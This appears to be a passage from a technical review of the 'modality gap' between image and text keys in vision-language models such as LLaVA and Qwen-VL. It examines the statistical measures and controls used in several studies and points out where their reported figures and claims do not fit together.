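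A high value is more informative because the gap must appear along many directions. This happens most easily when the gap accounts for much of the total variance. In PCA coordinates without rescaling, the first few components can dominate almost every projection, so if one of them separates the modalities, most random directions will also show the separation.

Histograms also cause an error in the opposite direction. Two samples from the same distribution never have exactly the same counts, and because JS divergence cannot be negative, every chance difference pushes it up. With B bins and reasonably full counts, the average excess is roughly

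(B − 1)(1/m + 1/n) / (8 ln 2) bits

With 50 bins, the bias is 0.035 bits at 500 tokens per group and 0.0014 bits at 12,500 tokens per group. It grows with fewer tokens or more bins. Text is particularly affected because LLaVA prompts have far fewer text tokens than image tokens.

Taking the square root of the divergence raises a small bias from 0.0014 to 0.038 and shrinks the ratio between a result and its control. A divergence of 0.49 bits is about 340 times a baseline of 0.0014 bits, but the ratio of their square roots is only 18. Zheng and colleagues do not give the number of bins, so readers cannot calculate the bias for their data.

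### Distance between centroids

*MaLoRA* includes a simpler measure, which Zheng and colleagues call the "modality gap". They divide each key by its length, so that every key has length 1, and average the image keys and the text keys separately. The modality gap is the ordinary distance between these two averages, or centroids. For example, image keys of (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their centroid is (0.7, 0.7). Text keys of (1, 0) and (10, 0) both become (1, 0), so their centroid is also (1, 0). The distance between the centroids is √(0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.76.

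The distance can range from 0 to 2. It is 2 only if all image keys point in one direction and all text keys point in the opposite direction. It is 0 whenever the centroids coincide, even if the image and text keys share no direction, as with the two rows of keys on the horizontal and vertical axes in the previous section.

Normalising the keys removes differences in their length, which can affect attention scores in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It also makes the measure sensitive to anything that all keys share, such as the bias vector in Qwen2.5-VL's keys. For example, an image key of (0, 1) and a text key of (0, −1) are 2 apart after normalisation. Adding a bias of (10, 0) to both reduces this distance to about 0.2, although the unnormalised keys are still 2 apart. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL have no such bias vector, so a smaller centroid distance in Qwen2.5-VL than in those models would not prove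 that its modalities are better mixed.

This measure, too, is typically above zero even when the modalities do not differ. It equals the biased MMD when the kernel is the dot product of the normalised keys, and its typical value for keys that point in random directions is again √(1/m + 1/n). For 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens, this is 0.15.

### Linear CKA and the need for pairs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures similarity instead of distance. Researchers mostly use it to compare two networks that have processed the same inputs. They put the vectors from one network into the rows of a matrix X and those from the other into a matrix Y, with row 1 of each belonging to the same input, and so on. After subtracting the mean from every column,

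linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if inputs that are close together in X are also close together in Y. It runs from 0 to 1.

CKA depends on the order of the rows. If X and Y both contain the numbers −1, 0 and 1 in that order, CKA is 1. If Y contains the same numbers in the order −1, 1, 0, CKA falls to 0.25. MMD, JS divergence and centroid distance are zero in both cases because they ignore order.

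*Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses CKA to compare keys from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, with keys from Qwen3, a text-only model. The goal was for Qwen3-VL to pass its stored keys and values to Qwen3. The CKA between the two models' text keys was 0.95, while the CKA between Qwen3-VL's image keys and Qwen3's text keys was 0.34. Text keys are easy to pair because both models can process the same words. But no word corresponds to a particular image patch, so the image-text score depends on how the researchers paired the keys.

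Li and colleagues conclude from these scores that image tokens "occupy distinct subspaces", but CKA cannot establish this. If X has the values −1, 0 and 1 along one axis and Y has the same values along a perpendicular axis, their subspaces are completely distinct and CKA is 1. Adding 1,000 to every value in Y would not change the score, because CKA subtracts the means. The reordered example shows that the score can also be low when X and Y are not separated at all.

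CKA can also be high by chance when there are few rows. For two matrices of unrelated random noise with n rows and d columns, CKA is about d/(d + n), which is 0.99 for 50 tokens and 4,096 numbers per key. Real keys vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. Shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing CKA estimates the baseline for the actual data.

### Split-half controls

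All these measures need a baseline for how large they are when the modalities don't differ. Zheng and colleagues used split-half controls, in which they divided the image keys into two random halves and measured the distance between them, then did the same with the text keys. If the image and text keys are much further apart than the halves are, sampling noise cannot explain the gap.

The control is easy to pass, because random halves of one sample are close by construction. For the biased MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the average squared value over all random splits is exactly

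(1/m + 1/n) × (1 − average similarity between different keys)

The average squared MMD between the two halves of a sample depends on the size of the halves and the average similarity between different keys. The number of kinds of text in the sample affects it only through that average similarity. With halves of 12,500 tokens, the average squared MMD is 0.00016 if different keys have almost no similarity and 0.00008 if their average similarity is 0.5. The square roots are 0.0126 and 0.0089.

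The control therefore does not show whether the gap between image and text keys is unusually large compared with gaps within each modality. Suppose keys from ordinary prose lie near 0, keys from computer code near 10 and image keys near 20. Random halves of the text would each contain both prose and code, so their centres would almost coincide, even though the prose keys are as far from the code keys as the code keys are from the image keys.

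A stricter control would compare prose with code, English with Chinese, or fixed system prompts with users' questions. For images, it could compare photographs with charts. If some of these distances were as large as the image-text distance, the gap would be hard to attribute to modality itself. The groups should be the same size in every comparison, because the floor of MMD and the bias of JS divergence both depend on group size.

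### Permutation tests and dependent tokens

A permutation test turns the comparison with chance into a probability. It pools all the keys, assigns the labels "image" and "text" at random and computes the distance again. After many repetitions,

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Zheng and colleagues report p < 10⁻³, which needs at least 1,000 shuffles under this formula. Gretton and colleagues similarly resample the combined data to find how large MMD gets when the distributions are equal.

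Few people would expect image keys and text keys to have identical distributions. A small p-value is evidence that they differ, but it does not measure the size of the difference. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest difference their test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many tokens can reveal a difference one tenth as large.

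The more serious problem is that these tests assume independent observations, which tokens from the same picture are not. Neighbouring patches often show the same wall or sky, and the tokens exchange information in every layer. In LLaVA-1.5, 25,000 image tokens come from about 43 pictures. If two tokens from the same picture have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction for clustered data reduces the effective sample size from 25,000 to about 430. Text tokens are not independent either, and the repeated keys of a fixed system prompt add no new information.

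Shuffling individual tokens treats them as independent, which makes p-values too small. If someone split 40 photographs at random into two groups and compared their image keys, this test would often give a significant result simply because each photograph has its own colours and objects. Keeping each photograph's tokens together during the shuffle would avoid these false positives.

To test the distance between image and text keys, researchers could take equal numbers of image and text tokens from each prompt, leaving out the fixed system prompt. In each shuffle, they would either keep all of a prompt's image and text labels or swap them all. With ten prompts there are 1,024 ways to do this, but only 512 are different, because swapping every prompt gives the same distance as swapping none. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.002, no matter how many tokens the prompts contain.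 With more prompts, large gaps would probably remain significant under this stricter test, but small differences, such as those between neighbouring layers, might not.

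## What the measurements found in LLaVA and Qwen-VL

Zheng and colleagues recorded keys in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B while the models answered questions from MMMU and MMBench-CN. MMMU is a set of college-level questions with pictures, used here in a version with ten answer options per question, and MMBench-CN is the Chinese version of MMBench. They labelled each prompt token as image or text and took its key at the output of the key projection, before rotary encoding and with all heads pooled. They did this in nine layers per model: three at the start, three in the middle and three at or near the end.

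For each layer, they reduced the keys to 50 principal components, plotted them with t-SNE, and computed MMD and JS divergence on samples of up to 25,000 image tokens and 25,000 text tokens. They do not report how many questions the samples came from or whether the text tokens include LLaVA's fixed system prompt.

The layer numbers are slightly uncertain because the methods list counts from 1 and the results table counts from 0, yet both end with layers 29, 30 and 31 for LLaVA. The final measurement could therefore come from the last of LLaVA's 32 layers or the one before it. The layer numbers below count from 0, as in the table.

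### Two readings of t-SNE plots

Zheng and colleagues report that image keys in the early layers form compact clusters surrounded by diffuse text keys. On MMBench-CN, the text keys form long trails that spiral around the image cluster. On MMMU, the image keys split into several smaller clusters, which the researchers match to object categories. They saw mild drift in later layers, but wrote that image tokens "rarely penetrate the high-density textual regions".

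The plots are reasonable evidence that most image keys have other image keys as their nearest neighbours. However, the smaller clusters on MMMU show that t-SNE also separates keys of the same modality when the pictures differ in content. A visible gap between two clusters therefore does not by itself show a difference between image and text.

Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reached a different view in *DAVID*, also from t-SNE plots. They were studying which stored keys and values a model can discard to save memory, mainly in LLaVA and Qwen-VL models. In their plots, image and text tokens start apart and gradually merge into shared clusters in deeper layers. However, they call the plotted vectors "features" and do not specify that these are keys. Hidden states could mix while keys stay apart, or the reverse, so the two sets of plots may not conflict, but neither is enough to establish how the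 gap changes with depth.

### The distances by depth

The table gives four of the nine layers for each model. In each cell, the first number is for MMBench-CN and the second for MMMU. The image–image and text–text columns are the split-half controls.

| Model, layer | Image–text MMD | Image–image MMD | Text–text MMD | Image–text JS | Text–text JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 0 | 0.800 / 0.838 | 0.011 / 0.006 | 0.009 / 0.000 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
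| LLaVA, 2 | 1.026 / 1.054 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.026 / 0.014 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.09 / 0.04 |
| LLaVA, 15 | 0.459 / 0.505 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.131 / 0.087 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| LLaVA, 31 | 0.195 / 0.234 | 0.012 / 0.012 | 0.067 / 0.024 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.16 / 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 0 | 0.926 / 0.899 | 0.011 / 0.012 | 0.009 / 0.006 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.23 / 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 2 | 0.405 / 0.603 | 0.012 / 0.012 | 0.107 / 0.103 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.12 |
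| Qwen2.5-VL, 13 | 0.044 / 0.132 | 0.013 / 0.013 | 0.053 / 0.072 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.14 / 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 27 | 0.010 / 0.009 | 0.013 / 0.013 | 0.020 / 0.013 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.12 |

The evidence that image and text keys differ is strong in the first layer. Both measures are high in both models and far lower in the controls. A gap is least surprising here because the image and text tokens have not yet mixed.

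After that the two measures diverge. Between layers 1 and 2 of LLaVA, MMD on MMMU rises from 0.95 to its peak of 1.05, while JS drops from 0.84 to 0.40. Between layers 16 and 31, MMD on MMBench-CN falls from 0.42 to 0.20, while JS rises from 0.33 to 0.46, so whether LLaVA's gap shrinks in the second half of the model depends on the measure. Zheng and colleagues write that other kernels and distance measures gave the same qualitative ranking of layers, but they report no numbers for these, and their two main measures rank LLaVA's layers differently.

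### The headline claims

The mean image–text MMD, over both models and all layers, is 0.408, which is 34 times the mean for the image controls (0.012) and about 8 times the mean for the text controls (0.053). The corresponding JS means are 0.46, 0.035 and 0.12, which give ratios of about 13 and 4. The abstract states that the gap between modalities exceeds the variation within each one "by several orders of magnitude", but all four ratios are below two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). The paper's conclusion repeats the claim using only the image control, which gives the larger ratio.

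The mean is also a poor summary because the values vary widely, from 0.009 to 1.054, with a standard deviation of 0.346.

Two medians in the text do not match the table. Zheng and colleagues put LLaVA's median MMD at about 0.6, but the 18 printed values have a median of 0.48. They cite a median JS of about 0.45 when discussing Qwen, but Qwen's printed values have a median of 0.39, the same as LLaVA's. LLaVA's gap is therefore larger than Qwen's mainly when measured by MMD, which averages 0.56 for LLaVA and 0.26 for Qwen. Mean JS is 0.48 for LLaVA and 0.44 for Qwen.

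They also describe the gap as robust across benchmarks. This holds well for LLaVA, but in layer 12 of Qwen the MMD is about three times as large on MMMU (0.134) as on MMBench-CN (0.042). The gap in the middle of Qwen therefore seems to depend on the prompts as well as the model.

### Qwen's last layers

In Qwen's last three layers, image–text MMD is between 0.009 and 0.015. In five of the six cases, it is smaller than the image–image control in the same layer. Taken literally, this would mean that two random halves of the image keys are further apart than the image keys are from the text keys.

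The sample sizes are a better explanation. When a kernel is too narrow to register any similarity between different keys, the biased estimate of MMD stays at a floor set by the sample sizes. The floor is 0.0089 for 25,000 image tokens and 25,000 text tokens, and Zheng and colleagues report 0.0092 for the last two layers on MMMU. The floor is 0.0126 for image halves of 12,500 tokens each, and every image control in Qwen from layer 12 onwards is 0.0126 or 0.0127.

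The printed numbers seem unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggest that the kernel registered almost nothing in Qwen's last layers, so the low MMD there doesn't show whether image and text keys had merged or were still apart. In the middle layers, the image controls are already at the floor, while the image–text values are still well above it. The researchers could check this inference about the last layers by printing the average similarity between keys or by widening the kernel.

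Zheng and colleagues instead interpret the low MMD as showing that Qwen's image and text keys have similar means. They interpret the higher JS, between 0.26 and 0.41 in these layers, as showing that the two groups still differ in shape and density. But with a kernel of suitable width, a large difference in shape should have raised MMD too.

They also report p < 10⁻³ for every image–text comparison, including these. That may well be correct, since a permutation test on 50,000 tokens can detect a tiny excess over the floor.

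### The text controls

The text controls are too large to come from random halves of a big sample. By the floor argument, a value of 0.0092 on MMMU implies at least about 22,000 text tokens, or 11,000 in each half. Random halves of that size would have an MMD of at most 0.0135 on average, whatever the text. The text control on MMMU in layer 2 is 0.103, nearly eight times that limit.

Zheng and colleagues state that comparisons within a modality "consistently fall within the noise floor", which does not fit this value. This may be because they put whole questions into one half or the other instead of splitting the tokens individually, so that the distance includes real differences between the questions. If so, the text control is the more useful of the two, because it gives some idea of how far apart two collections of text can be.

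Compared with the differences within text, the image–text gap looks much less exceptional in the later layers of Qwen. Image–text MMD is lower than text–text MMD in 9 of Qwen's 18 combinations of layer and benchmark, all in the middle or late layers. MMD may be unreliable in those layers, but JS also makes the gap look less exceptional in some cases. In layer 26 on MMBench-CN, JS is 0.26 between image and text, and 0.21 between the two halves of the text.

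The text control for LLaVA's first layer on MMMU is oddly low, at 0.0000. The biased estimate can hardly produce that value unless the two halves are practically identical. It could be a mistake, or the researchers may have calculated it differently from the other entries.

The controls also suggest that the printed JS values are probably square roots of divergences, which the paper does not specify. Qwen's image controls average 0.037, close to the square root of the bias expected from 50 histogram bins and 12,500 tokens per half. Without a square root, a bias of 0.037 bits would require more than a thousand bins. If the values are square roots, the divergences compared in layer 26 are 0.07 and 0.045 bits.

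### How tightly the image keys are packed

The t-SNE plots cannot show whether the image keys are really compact, but the MMD values allow a rough check. LLaVA's peak MMD is 1.054, which squares to 1.11, so the average similarities within the two groups must add up to at least 1.11. The image control for the same layer and benchmark is 0.0114. With 12,500 tokens in each half, that implies an average similarity of about 0.2 between image keys, so the average between text keys would have to be at least 0.9.

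By this calculation, the text keys in that layer were packed more tightly than the image keys, although the plots seem to show the reverse. The estimate uses a single random split, so the exact figures could be inaccurate.

Researchers who compress stored keys have used cosine similarity to measure how alike the keys are in direction. *KVCapsule* (2026) reports that the keys of image tokens are much more similar to one another than their values are, especially in early layers. *Mixing Importance with Diversity* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2-VL on prompts with images to the text-only Qwen2 on text. Average similarities between keys peaked at around 0.6 to 0.8 in Qwen2-VL and 0.2 to 0.4 in Qwen2.

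These results support the idea that image keys are compact, but in a different sense, because they are based on cosine similarity rather than distance. Cosine similarity is high whenever keys share a large common component. Zheng and colleagues removed any component shared by all keys when they subtracted the mean of each dimension before measuring distances. Image keys could therefore point in similar directions in the raw data and still be spread out in the standardised data.

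Pooling the heads can also hide differences between them. In their work on compression, Liu and colleagues found that average similarity in Qwen2-VL-7B was above 0.9 in some heads and below 0.3 in others, and the pattern was consistent across tasks. If image and text keys overlap in one head and are far apart in another, a single distance for the whole layer describes neither head accurately. Measuring each head separately would have produced 36 image–text comparisons per benchmark in Qwen2.5-VL (four key heads in each of nine layers) and 288 in LLaVA.

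### The explanation from the adapters

Zheng and colleagues attribute LLaVA's larger MMD to its adapter and say Qwen's adapter brings the two modalities closer, although both adapters are two-layer perceptrons. The study's results would count against this explanation even if the designs differed as Zheng and colleagues describe.

A better adapter should make the most difference in the first layer, where the image tokens come directly from the adapter. But in that layer Qwen has a larger gap than LLaVA on both benchmarks and by both measures. Its MMD is lower than LLaVA's only from layer 1 onwards, after the language model has begun to process the tokens.

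The difference more likely comes from something inside the language model or from its training. Using the same kernel setting for both models may also explain part of it.

### The 2026 version

*MaLoRA* is a retitled 2026 version of the same paper. In it, Zheng and colleagues added a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and measured one early, one middle and one late layer. These are the values before fine-tuning, with MMBench-EN, the English version of the benchmark, first and MMMU second:

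| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MMD | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.44 |
| Middle MMD | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Late MMD | 0.16 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Early JS | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| Middle JS | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| Late JS | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.35 |

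As before, MMD is highest in the early layer and mostly falls with depth, while JS stays well above zero throughout. Qwen3-VL, a newer model, shows broadly the same pattern and has the smallest early-layer MMD of the three.

Some values closely match those in the first version. Qwen2.5-VL's early-layer MMD values of 0.93 and 0.89 are almost identical to the first version's 0.926 and 0.899 for layer 0, and its JS of 0.86 on MMMU is unchanged. However, the 0.926 was labeled MMBench-CN, while the 0.93 is labeled MMBench-EN. Chinese and English prompts could give the same MMD to two decimal places, particularly if the text has little effect on the measurement, but one of the labels could also be wrong.

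Other values conflict between the two versions. The first version gave LLaVA an MMD of 0.80 to 1.05 in its three early layers, while the second gives 0.51 and 0.54. The closest match in the first version is layer 14, which counted as a middle layer and had values of 0.51 and 0.53. In Qwen2.5-VL's late layer, MMD on MMMU was about 0.01 in the first version and is 0.23 in the second, higher than in the middle of the same model. A different layer, sample or kernel could account for each of these differences.

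The revised figures also give Qwen2.5-VL by far the largest gap in the early layer, so the claim that LLaVA has the larger gap throughout its layers no longer holds.

The late layer of Qwen3-VL has an MMD of only 0.02 but JS values of 0.47 and 0.35, much like the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL in the first version. An overly narrow kernel could again be the reason, but the tables include no split-half controls for comparison. If the researchers again took the keys at the projection, Qwen3-VL's key normalisation may also remove some of the measured difference.

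### Passing image keys to a text-only model

Li and colleagues studied the gap because they wanted Qwen3-VL, the sender, to pass its KV cache to the text-only Qwen3, the receiver, instead of writing out a message. The KV cache stores the keys and values of the tokens a language model has already processed, so that the model does not have to compute them again for each new word. The sender was given the picture and the question, and the receiver had to answer from the cache and a short prompt of its own. Both models had four billion parameters in one set of experiments and eight billion in another.

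A small network, the projector, converted the cache as it passed from the sender to the receiver. For keys, the researchers undid the sender's rotary encoding, applied a two-layer perceptron, and then applied the receiver's rotary encoding. They trained only the projector.

The simplest version of this relay was often less accurate than Qwen3-VL alone. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions require the picture, the receiver scored 13.4 points lower at the smaller size and 5.3 points lower at the larger. On MMMU-Pro, however, the relay scored 60.2 per cent at both sizes, compared with 55.1 and 58.8 for Qwen3-VL alone.

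To explain the losses, Li and colleagues compared the two models' keys on MathVision, a collection of competition mathematics problems with diagrams. In t-SNE plots of the smaller models, the sender's and receiver's text keys overlapped, while image keys lay apart from both. In the larger models, even the sender's and receiver's text keys were partly separate. The CKA scores of 0.95 for text keys and 0.34 for image keys come from the smaller models. The corresponding scores for values were 0.97 for text and 0.59 for images.

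The low score for image keys may partly reflect the pairing, since image tokens have no natural partners among the words and Li and colleagues do not say how they matched them. Image keys before and after the projector, which do have natural partners, scored between 0.93 and 0.96, while the image–text comparisons scored at most 0.34 for keys and 0.60 for values. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of modality from the effect of pairing in these scores.

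Comparing the keys of two texts that don't correspond word for word, such as the question and the answer, would help interpret the score for image keys. If the question and answer keys also scored about 0.3, the image keys' score would not be unusual. Li and colleagues include question and answer tokens in their full grid of scores, but they don't use that comparison as a baseline in their discussion.

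Projecting the image keys hardly changed their similarity to text, with a CKA of 0.31 afterwards. The researchers conclude that a light projector cannot remove the gap, but they trained theirs on 500,000 text-only examples, so its training included no image keys. It is still unknown whether a projector trained on images could close the gap.

### How the receiver used the relayed cache

Li and colleagues also measured attention, which Zheng and colleagues did not do in their first version. While the receiver generated its answer, between 9.2 and 11.3 per cent of its attention went to the relayed cache, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues call this "cross-modal attention decay" and attribute it to a mismatch between the receiver's queries and the sender's keys.

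This figure covers the whole relayed cache, including the sender's text prompt, which received the largest share. The image therefore received even less. But if the text also received only a few per cent, modality alone cannot explain the low total. A receiver might attend mostly to its own prompt and the words it has just written, whoever supplied the rest of the context. Measuring attention to a text-only relayed cache would show how much of the effect comes from the image.

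The result also concerns a receiver, Qwen3, that had never learned to use images. In an ordinary vision-language model, the layers that produce queries and keys have usually been trained on images together. A mismatch between Qwen3-VL's image keys and Qwen3's queries therefore does not imply the same mismatch within Qwen3-VL.

The image improved the receiver's accuracy even though it drew so little attention. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that controlled which parts of the cache the receiver could access, adding the image tokens to the question tokens raised accuracy from 33.0 to 58.9 per cent on MathVerse, a test of problems with diagrams, from 41.4 to 54.3 on MMStar, and from 45.5 to 59.4 on MMMU-Pro. These gains of 13 to 26 points may understate the image's value, because Qwen3-VL processes the question after the image, so the question's keys and values can already contain some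 visual information.

A second experiment tested more directly what reached the receiver. The researchers trained a linear classifier to name an object's colour, out of eight, from the output of the attention step. In deeper layers, the classifier was right 60 to 81 per cent of the time in the receiver and 98 to 99 per cent in Qwen3-VL. Much of the visual detail was lost, but the receiver's results were still well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

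As their own remedy, the researchers had the sender write a short plan after processing the picture and relay the plan's keys and values too. This raised the receiver's attention to the relayed cache to between 14.2 and 15.2 per cent, and raised average accuracy by 7.2 points at the smaller model size and 4.8 at the larger. The plan carried information from the picture, since accuracy on MMStar fell from 65.0 to 59.9 per cent when the researchers built the cache from a plain grey image. Attention to the image tokens stayed about the same, so the receiver gained access to more visual information through text tokens.

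## Where the separation comes from and how it changes with depth

Zheng and colleagues attribute text bias to the language model having learned from text alone before it received any images. They write that the bias "originates from the model's internal architecture", but training history is a different cause, and the architecture does not force the keys apart. If the adapter turned a patch showing a bus into the exact vector for the word "bus", the shared key matrix would give both tokens the same key in the first layer, before rotation. Training does not push the adapter towards this, because it rewards correct next words however the image tokens are arranged.

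One matrix produces all the keys in a layer, so we look for the cause of the separation in the hidden states, starting with those that enter the first layer.

### The gap at the input

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, drew one image token and one text token from each of 200 image-caption pairs in a dataset and compared the tokens as they entered the language model. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between tokens of different modalities. A linear classifier trained on two thirds of the tokens correctly identified the modality of all the rest, in every model and dataset they tested. Some words probably appeared in both the training and test sets, but that is unlikely to explain a perfect score.

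The gap is easy to detect but not very large. With every vector scaled to length 1, these averages imply that the centroids of the two modalities are about √(0.21 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.02) = 0.62 apart, on a scale from 0 to 2. The typical distance between two tokens is 1.26 within a modality and 11 per cent larger, 1.40, across modalities.

The gap may also help models tell images from text. Hua and colleagues gave models a picture with a mismatched caption, asked about the content of one of them, and removed the markers that label the picture and the caption. Accuracy stayed high for questions about the picture but fell to near chance for questions about the caption. The models could apparently recognise an image from its tokens alone, which would be harder if image tokens looked like text.

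### Earlier findings in CLIP and frozen language models

The term "modality gap" comes from work on CLIP by Liang and colleagues in 2022. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and their outputs occupy separate regions even though the encoders share a training objective. Each encoder's outputs form a "narrow cone", meaning the vectors all point in roughly the same direction.

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found similar cones inside a single language model. They froze the model and trained only adapters for images, video and audio. Text and the other modalities stayed in different cones, although they mostly activated the same weights. The overlap in the most active weights was 0.69 between two sets of image questions, and 0.67 between one of those sets and a set of audio captions.

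The two modalities were closer inside the layers than in the hidden states that pass between them. In a frozen variant of LLaVA-1.5, the cosine similarity between image and text was about 0.15 in the hidden states and 0.58 inside the layers, where it was highest just after the attention step. This is partly expected, because a text token's attention output can include values from image tokens. Shukor and Cord concluded that the architecture helps bring the modalities together because each layer moves the two cones slightly closer, whereas Zheng and colleagues attribute the separation to the architecture.

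### Why long vectors change slowly

Image tokens also enter the language model with much longer vectors than text tokens. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, argue that this makes image tokens slower to change. (This is a different group from the one that passed keys from Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.)

In these models, each layer rescales a copy of the hidden state, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original. The size of the update therefore does not depend directly on the length of the original vector, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. If the hidden state h has length ‖h‖, and the update has length C and makes an angle φ with it, the vector turns by an angle θ:

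tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

An update of length 1 at a right angle turns a text vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but an image vector of length 40 by only 1.4 degrees.

To see whether this happens in practice, Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a token's hidden states in consecutive layers, which is higher when the hidden state changes more slowly.

| Model | Image token length | Text token length | Ratio | Do image tokens change more slowly? |
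|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 | Yes, much more slowly |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 | Yes, much more slowly |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 6 | Yes, by a smaller margin |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 6 | Yes, by a smaller margin |
| Ovis 2.5 | 64.0 | 1.38 | 46 | Hardly |

The first four models fit the prediction, but Ovis 2.5, which builds its image tokens from a learned visual vocabulary, does not. Its image tokens are 46 times as long as its text tokens, yet the two change at nearly the same rate, so a difference in length is not enough to cause slow updating.

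The difference also shrinks with depth in at least one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *HiViS* that its image hidden states are much larger than its text hidden states in the early layers but about the same size by the last layer.

A hidden state's length does not directly affect its key, because the layer rescales the hidden state before the key projection. Li and colleagues make this point in arguing against an earlier explanation based on rotary encoding. A slow change in direction could still matter, since an image token that keeps its initial direction for longer also keeps more of the initial gap between image and text. However, each layer has its own key matrix, so keys can change from layer to layer even when the hidden states hardly do.

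Li and colleagues also offer a proof that unequal lengths drive image and text vectors apart, but it does not support their remedy. They assume that updates turn the vectors in random directions, so each layer multiplies the expected similarity between an image vector and a text vector by cos θ_image × cos θ_text, where θ is the angle each vector turns. They then show that this factor is largest when the two angles are equal, provided that the product of their tangents stays fixed. Shortening the image vectors changes the product of the tangents. In the example above, the factor is 0.71 with an image vector of length 40. Cutting that length to 1 makes both vectors turn by 45 degrees and lowers the factor to 0.50, so similarity would fall faster. The assumption of random directions also excludes the possibility that training makes the layers bring related tokens together.

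Their experiment is more informative than the proof. They trained LLaVA-style models on the same data with and without an extra normalisation layer after the adapter. This layer initially gave image tokens the same length as text tokens. With the layer, image and text tokens changed at more similar rates. With Llama-3.2-3B as the language model, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the layer at first lowered scores on two image benchmarks, MMBench and MMStar. After the researchers corrected for very small gradients, scores on five image benchmarks were 0.2 to 2.4 points higher than without the layer.

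So a small change in architecture can alter how image tokens develop even when the data stay the same. Li and colleagues did not test whether the change brought image and text keys closer. The largest gain with Llama was on MMLU, a text-only test, where the score rose from 45.2 to 53.2. MMLU has no image tokens, so the extra layer must have affected what the language model learned or retained during training.

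### Do image and text merge in later layers?

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) compares three designs that share the same vision encoder, data and training recipe. In the first, as in LLaVA, image tokens enter the language model in one sequence with the text. The other two inject image vectors into the model's layers separately from the text, one through added cross-attention blocks and the other through the keys and values of the existing attention step.

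In a projection of the hidden states onto three principal components, the LLaVA-style design's image and text states formed two narrow cones in the middle layers and gradually merged into one region by the final layers. In the other two designs, the image and text states stayed apart at every depth. This is expected, because those designs supply each layer with fresh vectors from the vision encoder, so the language model never updates those vectors.

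This comparison is good evidence that architecture affects the gap, but LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL use the design in which the gap closed. The plots come from a small model whose language model has half a billion parameters. Also, two groups that overlap in three components may still be separate in others.

Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem in *The Narrow Gate* by comparing full hidden states. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later LLaVA model, the median cosine similarity between image and text rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the last ones. They also clustered the hidden states and scored how strongly each cluster was dominated by one modality, where 1 means it contained only that modality. The score fell from almost 1 to about 0.6, so the modalities mixed substantially but not fully.

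Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, looked at smaller regions. For each layer they studied, they fitted 8,192 local neighbourhoods to the hidden states, using similar numbers of image and text tokens. They called a neighbourhood mixed if neither modality made up at least 80 per cent of it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the number of mixed neighbourhoods rose from 0 in layer 8 to 55 in layer 16 and 472 in layer 29, which is still only 6 per cent of the total.

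In Qwen3-VL-8B, the number was 464 in layer 9, 61 in layer 18 and 128 in layer 27, so mixing does not always increase with depth. Kachko and colleagues link the early peak to the extra visual features that Qwen3-VL adds in its first layers. That is plausible, but they did not test a version of the model without those features.

### Why the keys might stay apart when the hidden states merge

Zheng and colleagues report that image and text keys stay separate throughout both of their models. The hidden-state results seem to contradict this, but several differences in method could explain the conflict.

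Most importantly, a key matrix can enlarge a small difference between image and text hidden states. Suppose an image hidden state is (10, 1) and a text hidden state is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. If the key matrix divides the first number by 10 and multiplies the second by 5, the keys become (1, 5) and (1, −5), with a similarity of −0.92. A different matrix could remove the difference altogether, so the similarity of hidden states cannot be used in place of the similarity of keys, or vice versa.

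Timing may also play a part, because the last layer computes its keys from the previous layer's hidden states. Any merging in the last layer therefore happens too late to affect them. Zheng and colleagues also standardised the keys, so a gap in dimensions that vary little could be prominent in their data but almost invisible in an ordinary PCA plot of hidden states.

The word "merge" is also ambiguous. The image and text cones can come to point in similar directions while most small neighbourhoods still belong to one modality, as in layer 29 of LLaVA-1.5. The keys would then look merged in a PCA plot of the whole set but separate in a t-SNE plot.

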